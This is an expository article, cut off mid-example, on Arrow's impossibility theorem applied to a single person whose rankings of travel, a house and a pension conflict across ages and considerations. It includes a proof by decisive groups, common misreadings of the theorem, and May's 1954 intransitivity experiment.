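# Arrow's impossibility theorem and one person's conflicting preferences over time

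## One person with several rankings

The American economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. It is a result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members into a common one. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking while meeting a few conditions that look modest. He was thinking of the members of a society, but one person can also hold several rankings of the same options. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have asked whether the theorem applies in that case too.

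Suppose Ana must spend her whole inheritance on either travel (T), a house (H) or a pension (P), and she can choose only once. Her ranking of the three depends on her age.

| Ana's age | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | T | H | P |
| 45 | H | P | T |
| 65 | P | T | H |

Each of the three rows is an ordinary ranking and would settle the matter if it were the only one. Suppose Ana gives all three rankings equal weight by letting the majority decide each pair. She prefers travel to the house at 25 and 65, so travel wins by two to one. She prefers the house to the pension at 25 and 45, so the house wins by two to one. She prefers the pension to travel at 45 and 65, so the pension wins by two to one.

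So the majority prefers T to H, H to P, and P to T. Every option loses to one of the others, and if Ana keeps moving to whatever the majority prefers, she returns to where she began after three steps.

### Orderings, profiles and rules

The vocabulary for describing these conflicts comes from Arrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard definitions. An *ordering* is a ranking of all the options that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both, in which case they are tied. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Three options can be ordered in thirteen ways: six with no ties, six with two options tied, and one with all three tied.

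Each row of Ana's table is an ordering, so it shows which options she prefers but not how strongly. The first row would be the same whether Ana at 25 longed to travel or only slightly preferred travel to a house.

A *profile* is a list of orderings, one for each voter or, here, one for each of Ana's three ages. The whole table is one of the 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles that three voters can form from three options. An *aggregation rule*, which Arrow called a "social welfare function", is a function that assigns an overall preference to each profile. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are Ana's orderings at 25, 45 and 65, the rule *f* takes the profile ⟨R₁, R₂, R₃⟩ and returns the overall preference *f*⟨R₁, R₂, R₃⟩. Because the rule covers each profile, it has to give an answer for Ana's actual table and for any other rankings she might have had.

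Majority voting on pairs is one such rule. Another is to copy whatever ordering Ana holds at 65. A third gives an option three points for every first place, two for every second and one for every third. In Ana's case each option gets six points, so all three tie.

A *cycle* is a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. It breaks transitivity. Majority voting ranks T above H and H above P for Ana, so transitivity requires T above P, but it ranks P above T. Its result is therefore complete but not an ordering. Arrow ruled out such results by definition, because he reserved his term for rules that always return an ordering. Later writers, including the encyclopedia's author, usually state this requirement as a separate condition. Their usage is more convenient because majority voting still counts as an aggregation rule, even though it fails that condition.

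Profiles like Ana's are uncommon, at least by a simple count. Of the 216 profiles in which three voters rank three options without ties, 12 produce a cycle under majority voting and the other 204 produce an ordering.

### The same table with three voters

If the ages in the table are replaced with the names of three people, it shows a well-known voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. His first example, translated in Janet Heine Barnett's *The French Connection* (2020), had sixty voters, of whom 23 put candidate A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. All of A's supporters preferred B to C, so B beat C by 42 votes to 18. C beat A by 35 to 25, because 17 of B's supporters preferred C to A. A beat B by 33 to 27, because ten of C's supporters preferred A to B. Condorcet called such a result a contradictory system. He found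 that with three candidates, two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise verdicts are contradictory.

It did not trouble him much. As Barnett explains, Condorcet thought of voters as people trying to find the correct answer to a question, each with some chance of being wrong, and he read a cycle as a sign that opinion was uncertain. His remedy was to drop the verdict with the weakest majority behind it. In the example that is A's win over B. What remains is B over C and C over A, so B is elected. (How the method should work with more candidates is a matter of dispute, since Condorcet's description of it is obscure.)

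This remedy does not help Ana, because all three of her majorities are two to one and there is no weakest one to drop. Her case is also probably not the kind Condorcet had in mind. If her rankings at 25, 45 and 65 were three estimates of one fact, such as which use of the money would make her most content over her whole life, she could treat disagreement among them as error. But if she cares about different things at different ages, there may be no fact for her to be wrong about.

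Ana's preferences are consistent at each age, so the cycle comes entirely from counting them by majority. *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a text on the theory of voting, explains that any two majorities of the same electorate must have members in common, but different majorities can decide different pairs. Ana at 25 and 65 prefers travel to the house, and Ana at 25 and 45 prefers the house to the pension. The 25-year-old belongs to both majorities and therefore prefers travel to the pension, but the other two outvote her on that pair.

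### Considerations and ages

So far Ana's rankings have differed because she changed over forty years, but the same table can arise in a single afternoon. Suppose that Ana at 45 is still undecided and compares the three options by what matters to her. For enjoyment over the next few years, she ranks them T, H, P. For what she could leave to her children, she ranks them H, P, T, since they could inherit the whole house, perhaps part of the pension, and nothing from the trip. For freedom from upkeep, she ranks them P, T, H, because a house needs regular maintenance. These are the three rows of the table again. If Ana prefers whichever option does better on more of the three counts, she again prefers T to H, H to P, and P to T.

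An *aspect* is a consideration by which a person ranks the options at one time, such as enjoyment or freedom from upkeep. A *self* is the person at one time, with the ordering she holds then. Ana at 25 is a self, for example, but the term doesn't imply that several people live inside her. Where a point applies to both aspects and selves, *part* means either one.

There is some evidence that aspects pull people into cycles. By the early 1950s experimenters had found that people who compare options one pair at a time often give cyclic answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May explained this in 1954 by analogy with the voting paradox, since a person who prefers the option that is better by more criteria will sometimes end up with a cycle. The explanation fits the answers well, but they don't prove that people were counting criteria, because carelessness or a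 change of mind between two questions could produce the same answers. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Constanze Binder describes an "intra-personal aggregation problem" in which each of a person's identities, such as being a parent or holding a religion, has its own ranking, and the person has to combine these into one preference, all things considered. Binder distinguishes this problem from the older philosophical one of what makes somebody the same person at two different times.

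The conflict among aspects also comes logically first, because the conflict among ages can begin only once Ana has settled the conflict among her aspects at each age. A self, by definition, has an ordering. If her aspects at 45 leave her with a cycle, she has no ordering at that age, and the second row of the original table is blank.

People's values change over time, sometimes through their own decisions, as when they become parents or move to a new country, and sometimes through forces beyond their control. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew asks whether people should then decide by their present, past or future values, or by some mixture, and if so, which mixture. Economists who study welfare have the same difficulty. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) point out that these economists routinely model one person as several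 selves, which leaves open which self has authority over the others.

The definitions of ordering, profile and aggregation rule do not depend on what the rows stand for, so anything proved about lists of orderings holds for people, ages and considerations alike. But a condition on the rule may be reasonable in some of these cases and not in others. One may object to a voting system in which a citizen never gets her way, because it is unfair to her. Ana may be unwise to disregard freedom from upkeep, but it is hard to see how she could be unfair to it. Another difference is that a criterion, unlike a person, cannot change its mind about the options, as the philosopher Susan Hurley observed.

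Selves look more like voters, since each at least has a point of view, though how much more is disputed. Brian Hedden, in *Time-slice rationality*, holds that for judging whether someone is rational, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, go further and propose, as a claim about the brain, that people treat their future selves as truly separate persons. Their main evidence is that the brain systems people use to imagine other minds resemble those they use to imagine their own future. This seems weak support for so strong a claim, since a person might well imagine both with the same faculty and still care about her own future in a way that she does not care about a stranger's. Conrad Heilmann (2010), in *Rationality and time*, treats the selves as different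 but connected, and the connection can be closer or looser. Voters, by contrast, count as separate people however much they agree.

Ana's three selves also cannot vote on the same day, as three citizens can, because they exist at different times. The one who signs the papers has to remember or guess what the others want. In a post for a blog at Cardiff University, Pettigrew writes that someone considering parenthood decides on behalf of all her selves, and that she may owe something even to the past ones, whose sacrifices put her where she is.

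### What one ranking is for

The most obvious reason for Ana to reconcile her rankings is that she has to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences ties preferring to practical questions about what should be done. With an ordering, Ana can answer such a question for any set of options by taking the best, or any of the best if there is a tie. With a cycle, there is no best option. She could still decide by comparing two options and then setting the winner against the third, but the result would depend on which pair she compares first. If she starts with travel against the house, travel wins and then loses to the pension. If she starts with the house against the pension, she ends up travelling, and if she starts with the pension against travel, she buys the house.

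Planning requires more than a first choice. If Ana intends to buy a house but finds none she can afford, she needs to know her second choice. The steps she takes at 25 towards buying a house, such as settling in one town, also make little sense unless she expects to keep wanting one.

The third purpose is to judge how well a life goes. Ana at eighty may wonder whether her life would have gone better with the house than with the travels, and her former selves give her conflicting answers. Larry Temkin (2009) argues in *Aggregation within lives* that adding up how well each stage of a life went is often a deeply implausible way to find its overall value. If he is right, Ana needs another way to combine the stages into a single answer.

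Much of economics assumes that people have already combined their rankings into one. Arrow assumed that each person has a complete and transitive ordering, and regarded this as part of being rational. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, calls it commonplace to suppose that the theory of individual choice is in considerably better order than the theory of collective choice. Ana's table gives a reason to doubt this, because if people form their orderings by combining several others, the difficulty Arrow found in groups may already be present in each person.

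### *The Multiple Self*

*The Multiple Self* (1986), a book of essays edited by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, brought this question together with older ones about the divided mind. Its contributors, who came from philosophy, psychology and economics, considered whether the self is a unity or is divided in more than a figurative sense. They asked whether one needs several selves to explain self-deception or weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement. They also asked whether the tools that social scientists had built for conflicts between people would work for conflicts within one person.

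Most of the nine chapters in Elster's book deal more with the first of these interests. The philosophers David Pears and Donald Davidson wrote about self-deception, as did the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, who linked it to people's reasons for voting. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the mind as a consuming organ, and Serge-Christophe Kolm wrote the last chapter, on the Buddhist theory of "no-self". Only the eighth chapter, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause's "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's possibility theorem and the individual decision-taker", applies social choice theory to a single person, treating that person's conflicting rankings as Arrow had treated the rankings of different people.

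## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Condorcet and the writers on voting who followed him took one rule at a time and looked for its faults. Arrow worked the other way round. He listed some properties that one might want every rule to have, and then asked which rules have all of them. He found the answer while he was still a graduate student. A first version came out in 1950 in an article, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, and a longer one in his book of 1951. In its modern form the theorem reads:

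> If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, then no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions: unrestricted domain, overall ordering, weak Pareto, independence and no dictator.

A "voter" here is anything that supplies one ordering to the profile, such as a citizen or Ana at 25. Arrow described the conditions as value judgements that people could question.

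### The five conditions

Write xRᵢy if voter i ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if voter i strictly prefers x to y, which means that xRᵢy holds and yRᵢx does not. Without the subscript, R and ≻ stand for the overall preference that the rule *f* returns. (Arrow's letter for strict preference was P, but P is already Ana's pension.)

*Unrestricted domain* requires *f*⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ to exist for every list of n orderings of the options. For Ana that means all 2,197 profiles. Majority voting on pairs meets the condition. A rule that uses majority voting but gives no answer when the result is not an ordering fails it, and gives no answer for Ana's table. Arrow argued that if we choose a rule before we know anything about the voters' tastes, the rule has to handle any tastes they might have. The condition requires a rule to handle every ranking of the available options, however few there are,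 so a rule could meet it with only two options.

*Overall ordering* requires R to be complete and transitive for every profile in the domain. Majority voting fails this, as Ana's cycle shows. The rule that gives points for places meets it, because it ranks options by their totals, and numbers never run in a cycle. (If a voter ties two options, each gets the average of the points for the two places.)

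*Weak Pareto*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if x ≻ᵢ y for every voter i, then x ≻ y. This is a weak requirement, since it doesn't apply if even one voter is indifferent between x and y. Majority voting and the points rule both satisfy it. A rule that always ranks travel above the house and the house above the pension violates it, because Ana might prefer the pension at all three ages. Arrow compared rules of this kind to the belief in a social good that exists independently of what anybody wants. He thought one could reject weak Pareto only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

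*Independence*, or in full "independence of irrelevant alternatives", takes longer to explain because it compares two profiles. Suppose that every voter ranks x against y in the profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ exactly as in another profile ⟨R₁\*, …, Rₙ\*⟩. Then *f* must also rank x against y in the same way in both. Majority voting complies, because to compare x with y it counts only the votes on x and y. The points rule does not. Suppose Ana at 25 had ranked the pension above the house, with everything else as before:

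| Ana's age | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | T | P | H |
| 45 | H | P | T |
| 65 | P | T | H |

In the original table, the three options tied on six points each. Now the pension has seven, travel six and the house five. Travel has moved ahead of the house, although Ana ranks those two in the same order at each age as she did before.

The last condition, *no dictator*, is that no voter is a dictator. A voter d is a dictator if, for all options x and y and in every profile in the domain, x ≻ y whenever x ≻_d y. Majority voting among three voters meets this condition, since any two can outvote the third. The rule that copies Ana's ordering at 65 fails it.

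The table below sets out these five rules for Ana's three ages.

| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Overall ordering | Weak Pareto | Independence | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, with no answer unless the result is an ordering | fails | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| Majority voting on pairs | meets | fails | meets | meets | meets |
| Always T, then H, then P | meets | meets | fails | meets | meets |
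| Points for places | meets | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| Copy the ordering at 65 | meets | meets | meets | meets | fails |

Each rule breaks exactly one condition. None of the five is redundant, because if we drop any one of them, some rule satisfies the other four. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all five, including any compromise between majority voting and points.

As Endriss and Grandi note in *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a rule can meet the other conditions only if there are fewer than three options or it has a dictator. With two options, majority voting satisfies all the conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options. With a single voter, weak Pareto makes that voter a dictator, so the theorem holds trivially. With infinitely many voters, the last step of the proof fails. Sen (1999) remarks in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that these assumptions about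 the numbers of options and voters are "not perhaps the most unrealistic" that economists have ever made.

### The proof by decisive groups

The theorem has many proofs. The one below uses groups of voters that can settle a comparison. Arrow's original proof also worked by finding a "decisive" voter, as Feys notes in *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (2019). A group is any nonempty set of voters. It is *decisive* for x over y if x ≻ y in every profile in which all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the same idea in its proof.

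We also need a weaker notion. A group is *weakly decisive* for x over y if x ≻ y in every profile in which all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. This is weaker than decisiveness because nothing said so far excludes a perverse rule under which the group wins when all the others oppose it but loses when some of them also prefer x to y.

Let *f* be any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, overall ordering, weak Pareto and independence. The proof shows that *f* has a dictator.

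#### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose a group G is weakly decisive for x over y, and let z be a third option. The first claim is that G is decisive for x over z.

Take any profile in which every member of G prefers x to z. The other voters may rank x and z however they like. Now make up a second profile in which the voters keep their views on x and z but y moves to a convenient place:

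| Voters | Ordering in the second profile |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, then y, then z |
| Everyone else | y first, then x and z as in the first profile |

If there are more than three options, the rest can go at the bottom. Unrestricted domain requires *f* to give an answer for this profile. All members of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Since G is weakly decisive for x over y, x ≻ y. Every voter prefers y to z, so y ≻ z by weak Pareto. The overall ordering condition makes ≻ transitive, so x ≻ z. Every voter ranks x and z the same way in both profiles, so independence gives x ≻ z in the first profile as well. The first profile could have been any in which G's members prefer x to z, so G is decisive for x over z.

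We can replace the losing option y with any other option, and we can also replace the winning option x with any option z. Suppose the members of G have the ordering z, x, y, and everyone else puts x last and keeps their ranking of z and y. Then z ≻ x by weak Pareto, x ≻ y because G is weakly decisive, and so z ≻ y by transitivity. By independence, z ≻ y holds in every profile in which the members of G prefer z to y.

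If we alternate the two replacements, starting with the loser, we go round all six comparisons of three options:

x over y → x over z → y over z → y over x → z over x → z over y → x over y

Each arrow gives full decisiveness, so when we return to x over y, G is decisive for that pair, not just weakly decisive. This also excludes the perverse rule. If there are more options, the same replacements extend the result to them one at a time. A group that is weakly decisive for a single pair is therefore decisive for all pairs.

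#### A decisive group contains a smaller one

Now suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, with at least one member each. The profile we need is Ana's original table with its rows in a different order:

| Voters | In Ana's case | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Ana at 25 | T | H | P |
| G₂ | Ana at 65 | P | T | H |
| Everyone else | Ana at 45 | H | P | T |

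Because the domain is unrestricted, *f* must again produce an overall preference. All members of G prefer travel to the house, so T ≻ H. The overall preference is complete, so it ranks either travel strictly above the pension or the pension at least as high as travel.

If travel is strictly above the pension in the social ranking, G₁ has prevailed against everyone else, because the voters in G₂ and those outside G all prefer the pension to travel. By independence, travel is strictly above the pension in every profile where the voters divide this way over the two. So G₁ is weakly decisive for travel over the pension.

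If the pension ranks at least as high as travel, then it ranks strictly above the house, because T ≻ H and the overall preference is transitive. Only G₂ prefers the pension to the house, so in this case, by independence, G₂ is weakly decisive for the pension over the house.

In either case, one of the smaller groups is weakly decisive for some pair, so by the previous step it is decisive for every pair.

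#### Down to one voter

By weak Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. When a decisive group of two or more voters is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. (In the first split, the row for "everyone else" is empty, but the argument still holds.) Since the number of voters is finite, repeatedly splitting the decisive part ends with a single voter who is decisive for every pair. Whenever that voter strictly prefers one option to another, the overall preference is the same. The voter is therefore a dictator, which violates the fifth condition, so no rule satisfies all five.

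### Where the power comes from

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls the two main steps field expansion and group contraction. Field expansion is the more surprising step. Ana might think it sensible to divide the decisions by age. At 45 she would live in the house, so at that age she could decide between travel and the house. At 65 she would draw the pension, so at that age she could decide between the house and the pension.

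Independence requires *f* to treat each pair the same way from one profile to the next, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it does not require *f* to treat different pairs alike. A rule may also use facts other than rankings, such as who is rich and who is poor. In the encyclopedia's example, a rule may favour a transfer of money from Peter to Paul if Peter is the rich one and reject it if he is the poor one, even though each man wants more for himself in both cases. The expansion step removes much of this freedom. When *f* must also satisfy weak Pareto and overall ordering, a voter whose preference always prevails on one pair also prevails on every other pair.

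Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a division of labour of this kind fails even without independence. Suppose Ana at 45 ranks the pension first, travel second and the house third, while at 65 she ranks the house first, the pension second and travel third. At 25 she also prefers the pension to travel. Ana at 45 decides between travel and the house, and chooses travel. Ana at 65 decides between the house and the pension, and chooses the house. All three ages prefer the pension to travel, so weak Pareto ranks the pension above travel. The overall ranking is then a cycle, with the pension above travel, travel above the house, and the house above the pension. Sen was concerned with different people, each with a private sphere in which their own preferences should prevail, but the reasoning is the same.

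The proof also shows why the theorem gives no measure of how much power a dictator takes from the others. Under these four conditions, a voter who prevails over everybody else on one pair in one profile is decisive on every pair in every profile. Independence extends the result to other profiles, and the expansion step extends it to other pairs.

Newer proofs use other methods. In *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) considers rankings without ties and looks at one profile at a time. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the overall ranking matches some voter's and no voter with a different ranking could change the overall ranking by altering her own. He first proves, without assuming independence or weak Pareto, that a rule has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. He then takes a rule that satisfies independence and a profile that is not dictatorial, and rearranges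 the voters' rankings, without changing the overall one, until every voter ranks the overall worst option above the overall best. This violates weak Pareto. Unlike proofs that use decisive groups, this one usefully separates what it takes for a rule to have a dictator from why Arrow's conditions lead to one. Only the first part of the proof needs the number of voters to be finite.

### Common misreadings

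Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns what happens when preferences change and the options stay fixed. The name suggests that an option drops out, but that case falls under a different condition, contraction consistency. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) defines contraction consistency as the requirement that a candidate chosen from some field must still be chosen from any smaller field that includes her, as long as the voters' preferences stay fixed. Ana faces a question about contraction if she learns that there are no houses for sale, and one about independence if she wonders how travel and the house would have compared had she thought more highly of pensions at 25.

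Arrow is partly to blame for the confusion. He motivated independence by asking what should happen if a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their lists. In his 1950 example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth, x wins with ten points and z has eight. If we remove y and count again with three, two and one points, x and z tie with seven each.

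This is awkward for the points rule, especially as every voter prefers x to y, but it does not violate independence. Independence restricts how results may differ between profiles, and there is only one profile here, since nobody has changed their mind. If the officials had kept the first totals and crossed out y, x would still have beaten z. Any overall ordering has this property, since the best of four options is also the best of any three that include it. The points rule can therefore pass the test of the dead candidate and still break independence, as it does for Ana. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused independence with another condition, while Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later took the opposite view.

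The word "irrelevant" is also misleading because independence excludes preferences about options that are available. Gerry Mackie's example is the American presidential election of 2000, between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. It seems right that the comparison of Gore with Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not standing. But independence also excludes what they thought of Nader, who was. In 1963 Arrow offered another defence, that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not available. This supports leaving out Lincoln but hardly Nader, since pollsters could ask about him as easily as about the other two. Iain McLean has a better argument, that without independence voters can gain a great deal by misreporting their rankings, though this assumes that voters are able to lie.

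The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. He wrote that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new overall ordering, but we have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. If he is right, what Ana should prefer given her actual rankings has no bearing on what she should have preferred given different ones, and there is no reason to require independence. The encyclopedia entry calls it surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition, given how much depends on it.

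The word "dictator" causes trouble too. The definition says only that the overall preference always agrees with one voter's strict preferences, and this can happen without that voter having any control. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a man with no tastes of his own who adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member. In every profile that can arise Zelig is on the winning side, so by Arrow's definition he is a dictator, although he only follows. (In an unrestricted domain the example doesn't work, because there are also profiles in which Zelig stands alone.)

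Ana at 25 can adopt a rule with an unrestricted domain and a dictator and still make the decision herself. Suppose that, after some thought, she resolves to do whatever she will prefer at 65. The 65-year-old is the dictator, but the 25-year-old chose the rule and acts on it. Ana's preferences at other ages can also still matter under a dictator. If Ana at 65 is indifferent between travel and the house, her ordering at 45 can decide between them.

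Finally, the theorem implies that a rule that satisfies the other four conditions must fail to return an ordering for at least one profile. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves the theorem in this form. If the rule's result is complete, the failure is a loop like Ana's, except that one or two of its three steps may be ties. People sometimes wrongly take the theorem to mean that every attempt to combine rankings ends in a cycle. The theorem does not establish how often a rule fails in this way, and Arrow noted in 1950 that the paradox "need not occur". A rule that breaks one of the other conditions need never produce a cycle.

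Ana's table can have an acceptable answer without contradicting the theorem. She ranks no two options in the same order at all three ages, so weak Pareto rules out none of the thirteen orderings, and she could adopt any of them as her overall preference. The theorem becomes a problem only when she wants her answer to come from a rule that also covers the other tables she might have had.

### From 1950 to 1963

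Arrow's original conditions differed slightly from the present five. Overall ordering was part of his definition, and he required a rule to cover only a sufficiently wide range of "admissible" orderings, rather than all of them. He included independence and the ban on dictators, but had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. *Positive association* requires that if x is above y overall, and x then rises or stays where it is in each voter's ordering while nothing else changes, x remains above y overall. *Non-imposition* requires that for any two options, at least one profile puts the first strictly above the second overall.

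Non-imposition, positive association and independence together imply weak Pareto. By non-imposition, society ranks x above y in some profile. If we move x to the top of every voter's ordering in that profile, society still ranks x above y, by positive association. Every voter now prefers x to y, so by independence society ranks x above y in every profile where all voters prefer x to y.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* proves the theorem for only two voters and three options to keep the proof simple, although Arrow stated that the result holds for any number of voters. He first showed that if one voter ever prevails on a pair of options against the other's opposition, that voter prevails on every pair and is a dictator. If there is no dictator, the result must be a tie whenever the two voters disagree about a pair.

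Compromising by declaring a tie whenever two selves disagree can also fail once there are three options. With only two selves, suppose Ana at 25 ranks T, H, P, and Ana at 65 ranks P, T, H. Both prefer travel to the house, so travel ranks above the house. They disagree about the house and the pension, so those two tie. Travel must therefore rank above the pension. But the two selves also disagree about travel and the pension, so the rule requires a tie there, which is a contradiction.

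The second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (Arrow 1963) left the 1951 text largely unchanged and added a long commentary. In the commentary, Arrow replaced positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto. He also required the rule to handle every logically possible profile, because Julian Blau had found a mistake in the 1951 theorem, whose domain condition was too weak. Later textbooks mostly use this version of the theorem.

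### Why only rankings

The rule *f* receives only orderings, with no information about how strong the preferences are. This restriction is easy to overlook because Arrow built it into the framework instead of listing it as a condition.

Arrow left out such information on purpose. In 1950 he assumed that utility, the economists' term for how much a person gets from an option, "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". In the book he wrote that it seems to make no sense to add one person's utility, a magnitude in that person's mind, to another's. He thought that even if each person's preferences have a definite strength, nothing determines how strongly one person must prefer x to offset another's preference for y.

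He was following the prevailing view among economists. As Sen recounts, utilitarian economists from Francis Edgeworth to Arthur Pigou had judged policies by the total utility of everyone affected, which requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others, influenced by logical positivism, persuaded their colleagues that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote in 1938. Without these comparisons, economists had little more to work with than people's rankings, which were all Condorcet had, and weak Pareto was almost the only principle on which they could still agree. Weak Pareto doesn't rank two options when people disagree about them, and Arrow was looking for a principle that would.

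Late in life, Arrow accepted that grades such as "good" or "bad" could give a rule more information than rankings do. His original reason for using only rankings was about comparing different people. At 65, Ana can remember what it was like at 25 to want to travel, but she has no such access to a fellow citizen's mind. Her memory may be unreliable, but that alone doesn't show that her earlier mind is as closed to her as a stranger's.

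## Steedman and Krause's divided decision-taker

Kenneth May, a mathematician at Carleton College, was one of the first people to review Arrow's book. Two years later, in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied the voting paradox to a single person, with criteria in place of voters. His target was utility theory, in which economists represent preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Numbers can't be ordered in a cycle, so no utility function can represent cyclic preferences, and a test for cycles is also a test of whether a utility function exists.

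### May's experiment

May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners described by their intelligence, beauty and wealth. Moscati (2004) outlines the design in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* and calls it "simple and pretty informal".

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

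This table is the same as Ana's, with different names. The students chose between two partners at a time, at different times, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of the 62, or 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May's explanation was that they had chosen whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

May's 17 cycles all ran in the predicted direction, though their share, 27 per cent of the students, is about what chance would give. Three choices between two partners can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. Students who tossed coins would therefore produce 15 or 16 cycles, about half of them in each direction. If the 17 cycles had come from coin tosses, the chance of all of them running in the predicted direction would be one in 131,072.

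Carelessness is harder to exclude. A student who goes by intelligence alone ranks the partners x, y, z. If she slips only on the choice between x and z, she gives the answers that May predicted. One slip can do the same for a student who goes by beauty or wealth alone. Such slips could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. Even if these students slipped on one question in three, the rate that yields the most cycles of this kind, we should expect only about nine cycles from 62 students.

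The other 45 students cannot have counted criteria on all three questions, since that would have produced the cycle for them too. They may have gone by one criterion or weighed all three, but a single table of partners is not enough to tell which.

Other economists disagreed about what the experiment meant. Some reasonably blamed the cycles on the rule against ties, since a student who thought the three partners equally good but had to choose might well count criteria to break the tie. In a 1961 survey, Hendrik Houthakker called May's results "encouraging" for transitivity, which Moscati finds odd.

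Two other tests from the same years seemed to favour transitivity. In December 1952, at the Chicago session where May first presented his results, the economist Andreas Papandreou, later prime minister of Greece, reported that he had found no evidence against transitivity. In the version he published in 1957, he had 18 students choose between sets of four tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. Papandreou allowed for people who choose differently on different days. If a student usually chose x over y and y over z, he required only that she choose x over z at least as often as y over z. He could not reject this hypothesis in at least 704 of 810 cases.

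Moscati points out that the two results are compatible because Papandreou tested a different condition from May's. His tickets also gave May's kind of cycle little chance to appear. The three sets rank in one order by love of basketball and in the reverse order by love of concerts, so counting the two rankings gives ties and no cycle.

The sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the questions two months later. He found 341 cyclic patterns the first time and 336 the second, and only three students had none. But more than 90 per cent of the cycles from the first round did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together. Rose concluded that the cycles that did not recur came from carelessness and the others from indifference. This is convincing for his own questions, but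 he asked only about seriousness and did not set criteria against each other as May had done, so his study does little to challenge May's explanation.

May thought that economists should ask "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?" rather than whether preferences are transitive. He answered that cycles arise when preferences rest on several conflicting criteria, and added that the bundles of goods in economic theory can create such conflicts as easily as marriage partners can. He also suggested that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately. This is a strong claim to base on 17 students' preferences among imaginary spouses, though he had the theoretical argument as well. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* repeats that argument with three universities, which one might compare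 by research, teaching and influence outside the university. If the three criteria matter about equally, Nurmi finds it natural to prefer whichever of two universities is better on most of them, and a resulting cycle is then no sign of confusion.

### The theorem inside one person

May showed that one rule, counting criteria, produces a cycle from one table. This is Condorcet's result in a new setting, and it leaves open whether a person could avoid cycles by combining criteria differently. Arrow's theorem covers all the ways of combining them. In 1986 the economist Ian Steedman and the mathematician Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to "the individual decision-taker", a phrase from the title of their chapter in *The Multiple Self*.

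The title also names Goethe's Faust, who complains that "Two souls, alas, do dwell within this breast". Two souls are enough for Arrow's theorem to apply, although majority voting needs at least three voters to produce a cycle. Otto von Bismarck came closer to the general case when he said that Faust had two souls, but "I have a whole squabbling crowd". The blogger Robert Vienneau collected this remark along with others on the divided mind.

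Vienneau (2009), in *Greek To Me*, restates some of Arrow's conditions for a single chooser, using the choice of a car as his example. Suppose Ben is choosing between three makes of car, A, B and C, and cares about fuel economy, room and price.

| Aspect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | A | C | B |
| Room | B | A | C |
| Price | A | B | C |

Each row is an ordering, just as a voter's would be, so the five conditions apply to Ben's way of making up his mind.

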